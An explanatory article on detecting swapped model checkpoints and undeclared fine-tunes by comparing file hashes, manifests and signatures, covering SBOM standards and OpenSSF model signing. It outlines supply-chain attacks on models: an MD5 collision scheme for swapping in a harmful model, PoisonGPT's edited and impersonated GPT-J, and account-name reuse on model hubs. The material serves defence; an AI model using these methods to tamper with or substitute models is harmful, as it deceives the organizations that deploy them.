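# Detecting Swapped Model Checkpoints and Undeclared Fine-Tunes by Comparing Hashes

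## Checkpoints, fine-tunes and the path from developer to production

An organization can compare hashes to check that the AI model it runs is the one it approved. When it approves the model, it computes and stores a hash for each of the model's files. A hash is a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes. Later, the organization recomputes the hashes from the files in use and compares them with the stored ones. System administrators have long checked downloads and software packages this way. The check matters more for AI models because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its files, and because people constantly publish altered copies of models under nearly the same names.

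### Weights and the files that ship with them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, including billions of weights that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Ordinary program code sets how the model multiplies and adds the weights, and their values determine what it answers. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights in one or more files. Training programs save many checkpoints along the way, partly in case of a crash, and the developer eventually releases one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing one model's descent from another, gives the full size of a model with seven billion weights as about 15 GB. The largest open models need hundreds of gigabytes, so their developers split the weights across many files, in some cases more than two hundred.

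*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) makes a useful distinction between checkpoints and files such as training scripts and configuration files. A competent reader can work out what a script or configuration file does because its logic is written out. A checkpoint, however, holds learned values in very long lists of decimals, and no one can tell how the model will behave by inspection alone.

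Several small files accompany the weights. The configuration gives the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into a single text for the model. Some releases also include an adapter, a file of extra weights that the next part covers. In *GLM-5.2_5layer*, a cut-down test copy of a large model published by the Hugging Face user Pinaster, the chat template takes up about 5 kB and the configuration 3.7 kB, out of 45.7 GB. Yet a changed chat template sends different text to the same weights, which can change the answers. An organization that approves "the model" has therefore approved the whole folder, including the small files.

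Two file formats dominate among open models. One is Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed. According to docs.rs' *safetensors 0.6.2*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, the header lists each block of weights with its number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file holds the values. Safetensors replaces pickle, an older Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. A Safetensors file has no executable content, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* lists as the format's first advantage. This protects the machine that loads the file but does not show whose weights are in it.

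The llama.cpp project, which develops software for running models on ordinary computers, introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' registry of file formats. GGUF packs the weights, settings and tokenizer data needed to run a model into one file. The specification from ggml, the project behind the format, includes fields for the purpose of a fine-tune and the name of whoever quantized the model, but the person making the file chooses whether to fill them in. One hash covers all the weights and settings in a GGUF file, whereas a safetensors release needs a separate hash for each of its files.

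### Three ways of making a new model from an old one

Few organizations train a model from scratch. Most take an existing one and alter it, usually by fine-tuning it, adding an adapter or quantizing it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, typically on a much smaller and more specialized dataset, such as a company's support conversations or a collection of legal documents. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but the architecture stays the same. The new checkpoint therefore has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and at the same precision its files are almost the same size. If someone also keeps the file names, a directory listing gives no sign of the change.

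An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each large table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B of 4,096 by 8 and an A of 8 by 4,096 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A team can therefore store a dozen specialized versions of a model as one set of base files and a dozen small adapters. An adapter works only with the base checkpoint it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that loading it onto a different one produces undefined behavior. An engineer can also add BA to W permanently and save the result as an ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint with new weight files.

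In quantization, a conversion program rewrites a model's weights with fewer bits each, without any training. The model then needs less memory and usually runs faster, but loses some accuracy. Many developers release weights at 16 bits each. *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user vcruz305, offers one version of a recent model at 4.81 bits per weight and a smaller one at 2.91. For a seven-billion-weight model, Bin Adil and Aamir report a quantized file of 4.4 GB, down from roughly 15 GB. A quantized file has almost nothing in common with the original file, although people commonly treat the two as the same model.

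These steps can follow one another. One person fine-tunes a model, another quantizes the fine-tune, and a third trains an adapter for the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces such lineages across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reports that they vary widely in size and structure. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original. Public records of these lineages are poor, so a company cannot rely on Hugging Face to find out what it is running. The site had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, and the field naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

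### From the developer to memory

One example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights.

The path starts on the developer's own machines, where training jobs write checkpoints to storage and engineers choose one for release. The people who run those jobs and the software that automates the work can write to the files. Downstream customers don't see this stage, so the earliest hash they could get is one the developer computed before the files left its machines.

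The next stage is the model hub, a public site from which people download models. Zhipu AI publishes on Hugging Face under the account name zai-org, where the entry for *GLM-5.3* (2026) listed 442,064 downloads and a last change on 4 September 2026. The entry also includes a commit identifier, a 40-character string that identifies one exact state of the repository. The name "GLM-5.3" can refer to different files over time, because anyone with write permission on the developer's account can upload new files under it, as can anyone who steals a login or access token from such a person. The hub's operator also controls the underlying storage.

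Others also distribute models of this family. NVIDIA's *zai-org GLM-5.2* offers an 8-bit copy of the previous version in the company's catalog, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. The quantized files from vcruz305 come from an individual's account. Different people can modify each copy, and a company that downloads one relies on those people as well as on Zhipu AI.

A careful company downloads the model once, tests it, and puts the approved files in an internal registry, a storage system that tracks model versions. This is a good time to compute hashes, because the files that passed the tests are at hand. Machine-learning engineers can usually publish new versions to the registry, and its administrators can change anything in it. Automated build and deployment pipelines also have access. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that these pipelines hold credentials for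 both model registries and production clusters, so an attacker who takes over one pipeline may be able to alter a model at several points. Files in the registry can also change for harmless reasons. For example, an engineer may quantize the model to fit the available hardware and save it under its old name.

A deployment tool copies the files from the registry to the serving machine, the computer that will answer users' requests. The machine's administrators, the deployment tool and any program with write permission on the model's folder can change the files there. Some companies skip the registry and have the serving software download the files from the hub by model name. Unless they also specify the commit, two machines set up a month apart may end up with different weights. A settings change can have a similar effect. Cesarano and Monperrus describe routing rules that send users' traffic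 to another model version while the original files remain unchanged on disk.

In the last step, the serving program loads the weights from the files into the memory of the graphics processors. It may attach an adapter or lower the precision of the weights while loading them. After that, the program and anyone with full control of the machine can change the weights in memory without changing the files. Hashing the files on disk therefore doesn't check what happens to the weights during or after loading.

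### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash algorithm computes a fixed-length string, the hash value, from a file of any size. The same file always yields the same value, on any machine. With a sound algorithm, nobody can in practice construct a second file that has the same value as a given one. The most common choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters. Two five-byte text files, one containing "hello" and the other "Hello", differ in only one of their 40 bits.

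| Content of the file | SHA-256 hash value |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The values bear no resemblance to each other. One flipped bit in a 15 GB checkpoint would have the same effect, so hashing suits model files well because it detects changes that no reader could find. The drawback is that unequal values show only that the files differ, not whether the difference is one stray byte or a completely different model.

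A hash value is also only as trustworthy as the place it comes from. If a company keeps its list of hash values in the same folder as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can compute the new value and replace the list too, and the comparison will succeed. A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the data, in practice from its hash value. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed this data and that nobody has altered it since. The intruder can still swap the files, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new list without the secret key. A valid signature does not show that the signer deserves trust or that the model is any good.

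### Why AI systems got their own bill of materials

The hash value must be stored where people and programs can find it. For ordinary software, security agencies recommend a software bill of materials, or SBOM, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its SBOMs for that component instead of asking every team what it has installed. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with seventeen partner bodies and published in July, added a hash value and a hash algorithm to the information that every component should carry. The first edition, from 2021, required neither.

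AI is software, so the ordinary list still applies to an AI system's code, but it has no natural place for the datasets behind a model or the earlier model it was derived from. Names are also a problem. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, warn that model names are not guaranteed to be unique, that organizations reuse and abbreviate them, and that nobody should identify a model by name alone.

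The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out the idea of a separate list in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Germany's federal agency, the BSI (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) listed seven groups of entries to add to those of the general SBOM. The group for models includes the model's hash value and hash algorithm. The agencies stress that the list is voluntary.

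Friedman and Leiserson argue that the list can hardly serve as a minimum when it binds nobody, and that some of its 48 fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. The criticism is fair, but it barely applies to hash values, because two companies that hash the same file with the same algorithm will record the same string. Friedman and Leiserson's own shorter list also includes a cryptographic identifier, or an equivalent, that identifies the exact version of a model.

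### The two events to detect

A swapped checkpoint is the simpler case. The organization approved one set of weight files, but different files replaced them somewhere between the developer and production, perhaps under the same name. An attacker may have swapped them, a developer may have updated a repository, or an engineer may have copied the wrong folder.

An undeclared fine-tune is a fine-tune running in production that is missing from the organization's record. The most likely source is a well-meaning colleague who trained the approved model a little further to fix a problem and told nobody. If the colleague saved a full checkpoint over the old one, the weight files have changed, just as in a swap. If the colleague used an adapter, the approved files are unchanged but there is a new file beside them, so the check has to detect added files as well as changed ones.

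The test for both swapped checkpoints and undeclared fine-tunes is to recompute the hash of every file in use, compare the results with the record, and act on any difference.

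## What the record of a model's identity contains

The comparison depends on the record made when the model was approved. If the record omits the hash algorithm, nobody can be sure of repeating the calculation. If it covers only one of nine files, changes to the other eight go undetected. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published on 12 May 2026, is the closest thing to an agreed template. It specifies how to record a hash value but not which files to hash.

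### The thirteen model elements

The agencies list thirteen elements for each model in an AI system.

| Element | What the author of the record enters |
|---|---|
| Model name | The producer's full name for the model, plus any alternative names |
| Model identifier | At least one identifier that software can look up, such as a package URL or a commit hash |
| Model version | The producer's label for this version |
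| Model timestamp | Date and time of the latest update |
| Model producer | The organizations that trained or fine-tuned the model |
| Model description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage |
| Model hash value | The result of hashing the model's files |
| Model hash algorithm | The algorithm that produced that result |
| Model properties | Architecture, number of weights and similar facts |
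| Model input-output properties | Types of data, context length, tokenizer |
| Model training properties | Kinds of training, including any fine-tuning |
| Model license | The license, and which parts of the model are open |
| Model external references | Links to a model card, papers or other documentation |

Readers have to take most of these entries on trust. For example, nobody can confirm from a model's files which data went into the training, though anyone can count the weights. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, as they describe in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*. They drew up a much longer form, with ten categories of entries, and tried it on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions called for unpublished or unverified information, and filling in such a form by hand took too much work to repeat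 for every model. The hash value avoids both problems, because a program computes it and anyone with the files can recompute it.

The agencies define the model hash value as the "output generated from applying a cryptographic hash algorithm to an executable component artifact", written in ASCII characters. The word "executable" suits ordinary programs better than weights, since a Safetensors file contains nothing to execute. Their example, a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", is more helpful but still broad. One company can hash its weights and another its configuration file, and both will have filled in the element correctly.

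The model hash algorithm is the algorithm that produced the hash value. The author should spell the algorithm's name as it appears in *Hash Function Textual Names* (2006), a registry from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The registry lists SHA-256 as "sha-256". A relevant authority, such as the US standards institute NIST, should also have approved the algorithm.

An author who does not have the model file, for example because their company uses the model over the internet and never receives the weights, should record the hash as "unknown". Later readers will then know that they have no hash to compare. If the field were empty, they couldn't tell whether somebody had just forgotten to fill it in.

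The elements are voluntary, although the agencies note that the law in some places may already cover some of them.

### The July 2026 list for all software

The G7 elements supplement the list for software in general, which CISA and its partners revised two months later. The revised list has eight entries for each component. Seven of them (name, identifiers, version, producer, license, hash value and hash algorithm) have a counterpart among the G7 model elements, and the two lists define a hash value in almost the same words. The eighth describes how components depend on each other, which the G7 agencies cover in a separate part of their list. The eight entries have no counterpart for the other six G7 model elements, which are the timestamp, the description, the external references and the three sets of properties.

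CISA and its partners specify hexadecimal encoding for hash values, while the G7 agencies ask only for ASCII, which also allows Base64, another common encoding. A SHA-256 value takes 64 characters in hexadecimal and 44 in Base64, and the two strings look unrelated even though they represent the same bits. A record should therefore use hexadecimal.

CISA and its partners also ask authors to distinguish information they do not know from information they are withholding. This distinction is useful for a hash value because a supplier that withholds the value has the file and could be persuaded to share it, while one that doesn't know the value may never have had the file.

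A third difference is less helpful for AI, because the general list lets an author leave out files that are not code, although the list may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. CISA and its partners count AI systems as software components, so they presumably expect a model to be listed somewhere. But a strict reader could treat weights, tokenizers and chat templates as data and omit them all. An organization that wants to detect swapped checkpoints should therefore not rely on the general list alone.

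The general list is also voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation.

### Why the algorithm belongs in the record

Different hash algorithms produce different values from the same file, and the values often look alike. For example, the Python Package Index page for Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a build of a tool for signing models, lists a SHA-256 value starting with 2914ac50 and a BLAKE2b-256 value starting with f7552282 for the same archive of about 68 kB. Both values are 64 hexadecimal characters long, so their length doesn't show which algorithm produced them. Someone who recorded one value without its algorithm and later computed the other would see a mismatch and might conclude that the file had changed.

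A match is also weaker evidence if the hash algorithm is broken. The naming rule does not prevent this, because the nine names in the IANA registry include md2, md5 and sha-1. The registry also omits some good algorithms, such as SHA3-256, which NIST has approved. The approval rule excludes MD5 but is less clear about SHA-1, which NIST plans to retire completely only at the end of 2030. The simplest way to satisfy both rules is to use SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512.

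The program that checks a model should have its own short list of acceptable hash algorithms. If it accepts whatever algorithm the record names, someone who can edit the record can replace that algorithm with a broken one.

### Second preimages and collisions

Whether a hash algorithm is secure depends on who made the approved file. In a second-preimage attack, somebody else made that file, and the attacker tries to build a different one with the same hash value. In a collision attack, the attacker makes both files and can adjust either one until their hash values match, which is much easier.

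A SHA-256 hash has 2^256 possible values. An attacker looking for a second preimage has to match one specific value, which takes about 2^256 attempts. A known shortcut for very long files reduces this to roughly 2^230 for a 5 GB file, which is still far too many to carry out.

A collision occurs when any two of the attacker's files have the same hash. Among *k* files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^256. A match becomes likely once *k*²/2 approaches 2^256, which happens when *k* is around 2^128, the square root of 2^256. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would still need about ten trillion years to compute that many.

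MD5 values have only 128 bits, so finding a collision would take only about 2^64 attempts even if the algorithm had no flaws. Because of its flaws, a laptop can produce one in seconds. SHA-1 values have 160 bits, so a collision should have taken about 2^80 attempts, but researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published one in 2017 after roughly 2^63. IANA's *Hash Algorithms for HTTP Digest Fields* (2023), a registry of algorithms for checking web content, lists both as deprecated.

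Suppose that a contractor delivers a fine-tuned model and the customer records its MD5 values. A dishonest contractor can proceed as follows:

1. Train a harmless model and a harmful one with the same architecture.
2. Add a small table of numbers to the end of a weight file in each model. Neither model uses this table when it answers.
3. Compute contents for the two tables that bring both weight files to the same MD5 value. Cryptographers call this a chosen-prefix collision, because the attacker can choose everything that comes before the computed part.
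4. Deliver the harmless model, which passes the customer's tests, and let the customer record its hash values.
5. Replace it later with the harmful one.

The customer recomputes the MD5 values and finds that they match. Researchers have also demonstrated chosen-prefix collisions for SHA-1, which take more computation. The contractor would fail at step 3 with SHA-256.

MD5 still offers some protection if an honest developer made the approved file. An outsider who wants to replace that file needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct one for MD5. This is why old MD5 lists remain adequate for catching download errors. But a company that takes models from public hubs rarely knows everyone who contributed to them, and using SHA-256 instead takes almost no extra effort.

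### Which files to hash

A model release consists of several files, so whoever creates the record has to choose what to hash. The options differ mainly in which changes they miss.

| Input to the hash algorithm | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| One weight file | Anything in the other weight files, the configuration, the tokenizer or the chat template, and any added file |
| Every weight file | Anything in the configuration, the tokenizer or the chat template, and any added file |
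| Every file in the release, listed in a manifest | Added files, if the checking program looks only at the listed ones |
| The whole release, condensed into a Merkle root | The same as for the manifest |
| The tables of weights alone, without the files around them | File headers, the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template and any added file |

Hashing one weight file is enough only if that file contains the whole model, as GGUF files often do. If a developer has split the weights across several files, called shards, each shard needs its own hash. Even then, someone could change the chat template without changing any of those hashes.

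A manifest avoids this by listing every file with its path and hash, so it also shows which file changed. Nathanson and colleagues require a manifest in AIRS, their framework for scanning AI models, and specify SHA-256 for weights, configurations and tokenizers. They tested the check on a 4-bit version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. When they altered a single byte in one shard, the program refused to load it because the hash no longer matched. The unaltered shard passed.

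The paths matter as well as the hash values. If a program checks only that each file's hash appears somewhere in the manifest, someone can swap the names of two approved files without triggering an alarm. The checker should compare the hash of the file at each path with the hash recorded for that path.

A Merkle root condenses a set of hash values into one. With four shards, a program joins the first two hash values and hashes the result, does the same with the other two, and then hashes the two results together. Any change to a shard changes the root. To check one shard against the root, a program needs only the hash value of the neighboring shard and the combined value of the other pair, so it doesn't have to read the other shards. For 200 files, it needs about eight such values. A root alone shows only that something differs, so an organization should keep the manifest too. Programs that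 sort the files differently will compute different roots even if the files are identical.

Hashing only the tables of weights helps to distinguish harmless repackaging from a changed model, because the hash values stay the same when an engineer regroups the model into larger shards or edits a file header. But these values cannot replace the manifest, because they do not cover the small files or, in GGUF, the chat template stored in the same file as the weights. Nathanson and colleagues recommend recording hash values for individual tables in addition to the file list.

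SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so a single processor core has to handle all of a 50 GB file. Some tools therefore cut the file into slices and hash them in parallel. Sigstore's *Releases*, the notes for the signing tool that Red Hat packages, gives a default slice size of 1 GB. Hashes made from slices don't match the hash of the whole file, even though both methods use SHA-256. The G7 element for the algorithm has no place to record the slicing, so the record's author needs to add it elsewhere.

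### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has turned the manifest into a standard file format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works for any model format and any size of model. A developer who signs a model runs a single command, and the program does the following:

1. It goes through the model's folder and computes a hash value for each file. By default it skips the bookkeeping files of Git, the version-control system that hubs use. The user can exclude other files, and the program records which ones.
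2. It lists the paths and hash values in a manifest and computes one overall hash value for the model.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a common layout for claims about software. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each hash value stands next to the name of its algorithm, so the two cannot become separated.
4. It signs the statement and places statement and signature together in an envelope.
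5. It adds what a reader needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything in a small separate file, usually called model.sig.

The model's own files stay unchanged, which is sensible because a signature inside the weight files would require a different solution for each format.

To check the model, a program first verifies the signature and only then reads the manifest. It recomputes the hashes from the files on disk, using the settings in the signature file, and compares them with the listed ones. According to a developer's tutorial, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the last step is to check the overall hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates verification on IBM's Granite 3.2, a model with two billion weights. Verification succeeds on the signed model, but after an engineer deletes config.json,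 the program reports a signature mismatch, although the weights are intact.

A signature over the manifest covers the whole set of files. Red Hat points out that if developers signed each file separately, somebody could combine signed files from different versions, for instance new weights with an old tokenizer. Each signature would be valid, even though the developer never released that combination.

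In version 1.1.0, Sigstore added an option that makes the check ignore files the manifest doesn't list. This is convenient when a program writes logs into the model's folder, but it also allows an added adapter to go unnoticed. An earlier version had a more serious defect. The command-line tool could report that verification had passed and return the success code even when verification had failed, so an automated pipeline would have accepted an altered model. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1. An organization can guard against similar bugs by occasionally altering a test file to see whether the check fails.

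Larger companies have been the first to adopt model signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes NVIDIA, reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM also signs Granite models, and its *Signature verification* tells users to make sure, before they run the check, that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

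### What a signature adds to the hash values

Because a signature ties the manifest to its signer, a company can download a model through intermediaries and still check it against the developer's manifest. CoSAI argues that this removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. The argument holds for companies that verify the signature themselves and know whose signature to expect.

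The second condition is easy to overlook. Anyone can produce a mathematically valid signature for a model, including the person who tampered with it. The program therefore needs the expected signer's identity. IBM's instructions, for example, name the email address that must appear in the certificate. An organization should store the expected identity with the hash values, because it may be hard to determine later which of several plausible addresses was correct.

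Secret keys can leak, and a thief can then sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training program proves its identity to a certificate authority, receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and enters the signature in a public log. The log lets users check the signature after the certificate has expired. It also exposes insiders who sign an unauthorized model in the company's name, if someone at the company reads it. Organizations that want to keep their internal models private can run their own private log.

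CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as early as possible, ideally right after training. If they sign only at publication, an insider could alter the model first, and the signature would cover the altered version. Users should verify the model after downloading it and again shortly before loading it, since it could be altered between the two.

A signature can also cover other claims, such as how the developer built the model or how it scored on a test. ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, build records and SBOMs can all take the form of in-toto statements. All three can refer to the same model by its overall hash, which is more reliable than a name. A valid signature proves that the developer made these claims, but the claims could still be false.

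### What the SBOM formats have room for

An AI SBOM needs a file format that programs can read. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both began with ordinary software. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared the fields of their framework with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. Ten of the fields concern the identity and integrity of a release.

| Identity field in AIRS | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
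|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Yes |
| Model identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Version or commit | Yes | Yes |
| License | Yes | Yes |
| Hash value of every file | No | Yes |
| Signature for the release | No | No |
| Merkle root of the folder | No | No |
| Evidence of who published the model | No | No |
| Hash value of the configuration | No | No |
| Declared model family | No | No |

SPDX had no counterpart for six of the ten fields, and CycloneDX had none for five. The missing fields were mostly the ones that help detect a swap. Both formats covered the name, version and license, which an attacker can copy. Neither had a field for quantization or adapters, and only SPDX had one for the base model of a fine-tune.

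In the table by Nathanson and colleagues, CycloneDX does slightly better than SPDX on identity. They conclude that SPDX is the better match for their framework, which is true of the fields for test results. Some of the table's "no" entries are debatable, since SPDX 3.0 lets an author describe each file as a separate element with its own hash, and CoSAI mentions SPDX as a possible format for the signed manifest. The comparison is best read as a list of information that lacks an obvious place in the formats. Two companies may store this information differently, and their programs may then fail to find it. The formats are also still changing, and a newer edition of the CycloneDX standard appeared in December 2025.

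In the meantime, an organization can keep the manifest and its signature as separate files and put the overall hash in the SBOM. Any program that can read the ordinary hash field can then find the manifest and confirm that it is the right one.

### A complete record

In this example, an invented company called Northgate Insurance has fine-tuned an open model with 7.6 billion weights to draft replies to customers. The release has nine files. The hash values below are made up and show only the first eight characters, but a real record needs all 64.

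| Path | Size | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 4 kB | 71c0e5aa… |
| config.json | 1 kB | d3928f16… |
| model-00001-of-00004.safetensors | 3.9 GB | 0ab7744e… |
| model-00002-of-00004.safetensors | 3.9 GB | e86d1c93… |
| model-00003-of-00004.safetensors | 3.9 GB | 45f20b7d… |
| model-00004-of-00004.safetensors | 3.5 GB | 9c1ea368… |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 28 kB | b2570fd4… |
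| tokenizer.json | 7 MB | 6fe8910c… |
| tokenizer_config.json | 7 kB | 18d4c72b… |

The loading program uses the index file to find which shard contains each table of weights, so the index file belongs in the manifest too. To obtain one value for the whole release, Northgate writes the manifest as plain text, with one line per file in alphabetical order. Each line contains the full hash, two spaces and the path. Northgate then hashes this text with SHA-256 and gets 8c41d7e2…. This is simpler than a Merkle tree and sufficient for nine files.

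The thirteen G7 elements then look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | Northgate Claims Assistant |
| Model identifier | pkg:generic/northgate-claims-assistant@1.2.0 |
| Model version | 1.2.0 |
| Model timestamp | 2026-11-16T09:40:00Z |
| Model producer | Northgate Insurance (fine-tuning); the developer of the base model (original training) |
| Model description | Drafts replies to questions about claims; not tested for legal advice. Lineage: full fine-tune of the base model whose manifest has the SHA-256 value 5b1e90c7… |
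| Model hash value | 8c41d7e2… |
| Model hash algorithm | sha-256 |
| Model properties | Transformer, 7.6 billion weights, 16 bits per weight, no adapters |
| Model input-output properties | Text in, text out; context of 32,768 tokens; tokenizer as in the manifest |
| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning on 41,000 earlier replies |
| Model license | Apache 2.0 for the base model; internal use only for the fine-tune |
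| Model external references | Locations of the manifest, the signature file and the test report |

Several of these entries go beyond what the G7 agencies ask for. The lineage identifies the base model by its hash value, so the files Northgate started from remain identifiable even if the developer later uploads new ones under the same name. The properties state that there are no adapters, so if one turns up in production, nobody can argue that the record left it out. The external references link to the manifest, which is needed to locate a change because the single hash value reveals only that one occurred.

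Northgate also has to describe the record itself. The G7 list has separate elements for this, including the author of the SBOM, the time of its last change, the tool that generated it and the author's signature. Northgate adds the identity that must appear in the signature and a note that each hash value covers a whole file rather than slices of it. It stores the signed record where the people and programs that can change the model have no write permission. When an engineer retrains the model, even briefly, the result gets a new version number and a new record. The old record stays in place as long as any machine runs version 1.2.0.

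## How a checkpoint is swapped and how the comparison reveals it

Northgate gives every retrained model a new version number and a new record, so each name and version refers to one fixed set of files. A checkpoint is swapped when the bytes in those files change but the name and version stay the same, whether the change is deliberate or accidental. For example, a thief might replace the weight files of Claims Assistant 1.2.0, or an engineer might copy the files of version 1.1.0 into the 1.2.0 folder by mistake.

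The manifest turns this definition into a test. Let R be the list of paths and hash values in the record, and F the list that a program computes today from the folder labeled 1.2.0. The two lists can differ in three ways:

- A path appears in both lists with different hash values, so the file has changed.
- A path appears only in R, so a file is missing.
- A path appears only in F, so somebody has added a file.

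The folder holds the approved release only if the program finds no difference of any kind.

A declared update also changes the bytes, but it comes with a new version number, and the organization can test the new files and record their hashes before using them. Some developers upload improved files under the old name and version. They mean no harm, but an organization that recorded the earlier hashes will detect a swap, and should treat it as one because it has not tested the new files.

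An impostor is a different model that somebody publishes under a name resembling a trusted one, leaving the original files unchanged. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports on an impostor that copied the description of an OpenAI release and reached more than 200,000 downloads. If a company approves an impostor, it records the impostor's hashes, so later comparisons find a match.

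PoisonGPT, the best-known early demonstration of a tampered model, was also an impostor. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. It used ROME, a method that alters a single fact by changing one table of weights. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Mithril Security then published the edited model on Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which drops one letter from the real name. If an intruder had put the same edit in EleutherAI's own repository, it would have been a swap, and ordinary testing would probably have missed it. A hash comparison would have caught it immediately, because changing one table changes the hash of the file that contains it.

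### Five routes to a swap

The most direct way to swap a checkpoint is to upload the replacement from a stolen publisher account. The new files then appear in the genuine repository, where the account name, description and download count are all real. The hub records the change in the repository's history, but a company that downloads models automatically is unlikely to read it. The account's legitimate owner can also replace the files.

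The second route is to register an account name that someone else has given up, which hubs may allow and which requires no theft. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this "model namespace reuse" in 2025. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the account name and the model name. After an owner deleted an account, a stranger could register its name and upload a different model to the old address.

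How easily users would notice depends on what the owner did before deleting the account. If the owner deleted it without transferring the model, downloads fail until somebody takes over the address. If the owner first transferred the model to another account, as companies do after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users have little reason to update their code. Once a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirection ends and users' code downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

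Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers registered one of these account names, uploaded a model that would connect to their own servers, and deployed it through the platform. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses that others could reuse. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment. The scans help Google's customers, but the open-source projects have to correct their own references.

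The third route is the company's internal registry, where engineers, administrators and pipelines can overwrite a stored version. A swap there is particularly hard to check for if the company fine-tuned the model itself. Northgate's model exists nowhere else, so no outside developer has published hashes for it, and Northgate's own record is the only reference.

Fourth, an intruder may break into the hub itself. Someone who controls the hub's storage could replace any model's files without stealing the publisher's password. The intruder might also be able to change the repository's history and the hash values that the hub displays, so an outsider would see nothing suspicious.

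The fifth route is downloading a model by a label that can move. A label such as "latest", or the name of a repository's main branch, points to the current files, and many programs use one when the user specifies only a model name. The publisher's next upload then replaces the model in production, even without an attacker. Unit 42 recommends that developers specify a fixed revision, which is the identifier of one particular commit. This also protects against a stranger who reuses the publisher's account name. Unless the stranger has uploaded an exact copy of the original repository, the new one doesn't contain that commit and the download fails.

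Even when a company requests a fixed revision, a compromised hub could return the wrong files. The company compares hashes on its own machines, so the result does not depend on whether the hub is compromised. Companies should use both, since fixing the revision prevents most accidental swaps and the comparison detects the rest.

### Comparing at download, promotion and loading

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one check after the download and another shortly before loading. An organization that keeps its own registry should add a third in between, when it promotes the model to production.

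| Point | What the program hashes | Reference | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Every file as it arrived, in a folder that no production system reads | The developer's signed manifest, or the organization's own record if it has approved this version before | Keep the files out of the registry and download them once more |
| Promotion to production | The registry's copy, which the deployment tool is about to distribute | The record from the approval | Stop the deployment and find out who last wrote to the changed files |
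| Loading | The copy on the serving machine, just before the program opens it | The same record, fetched from a separate store | Refuse to start, raise an alarm and keep the files as evidence |

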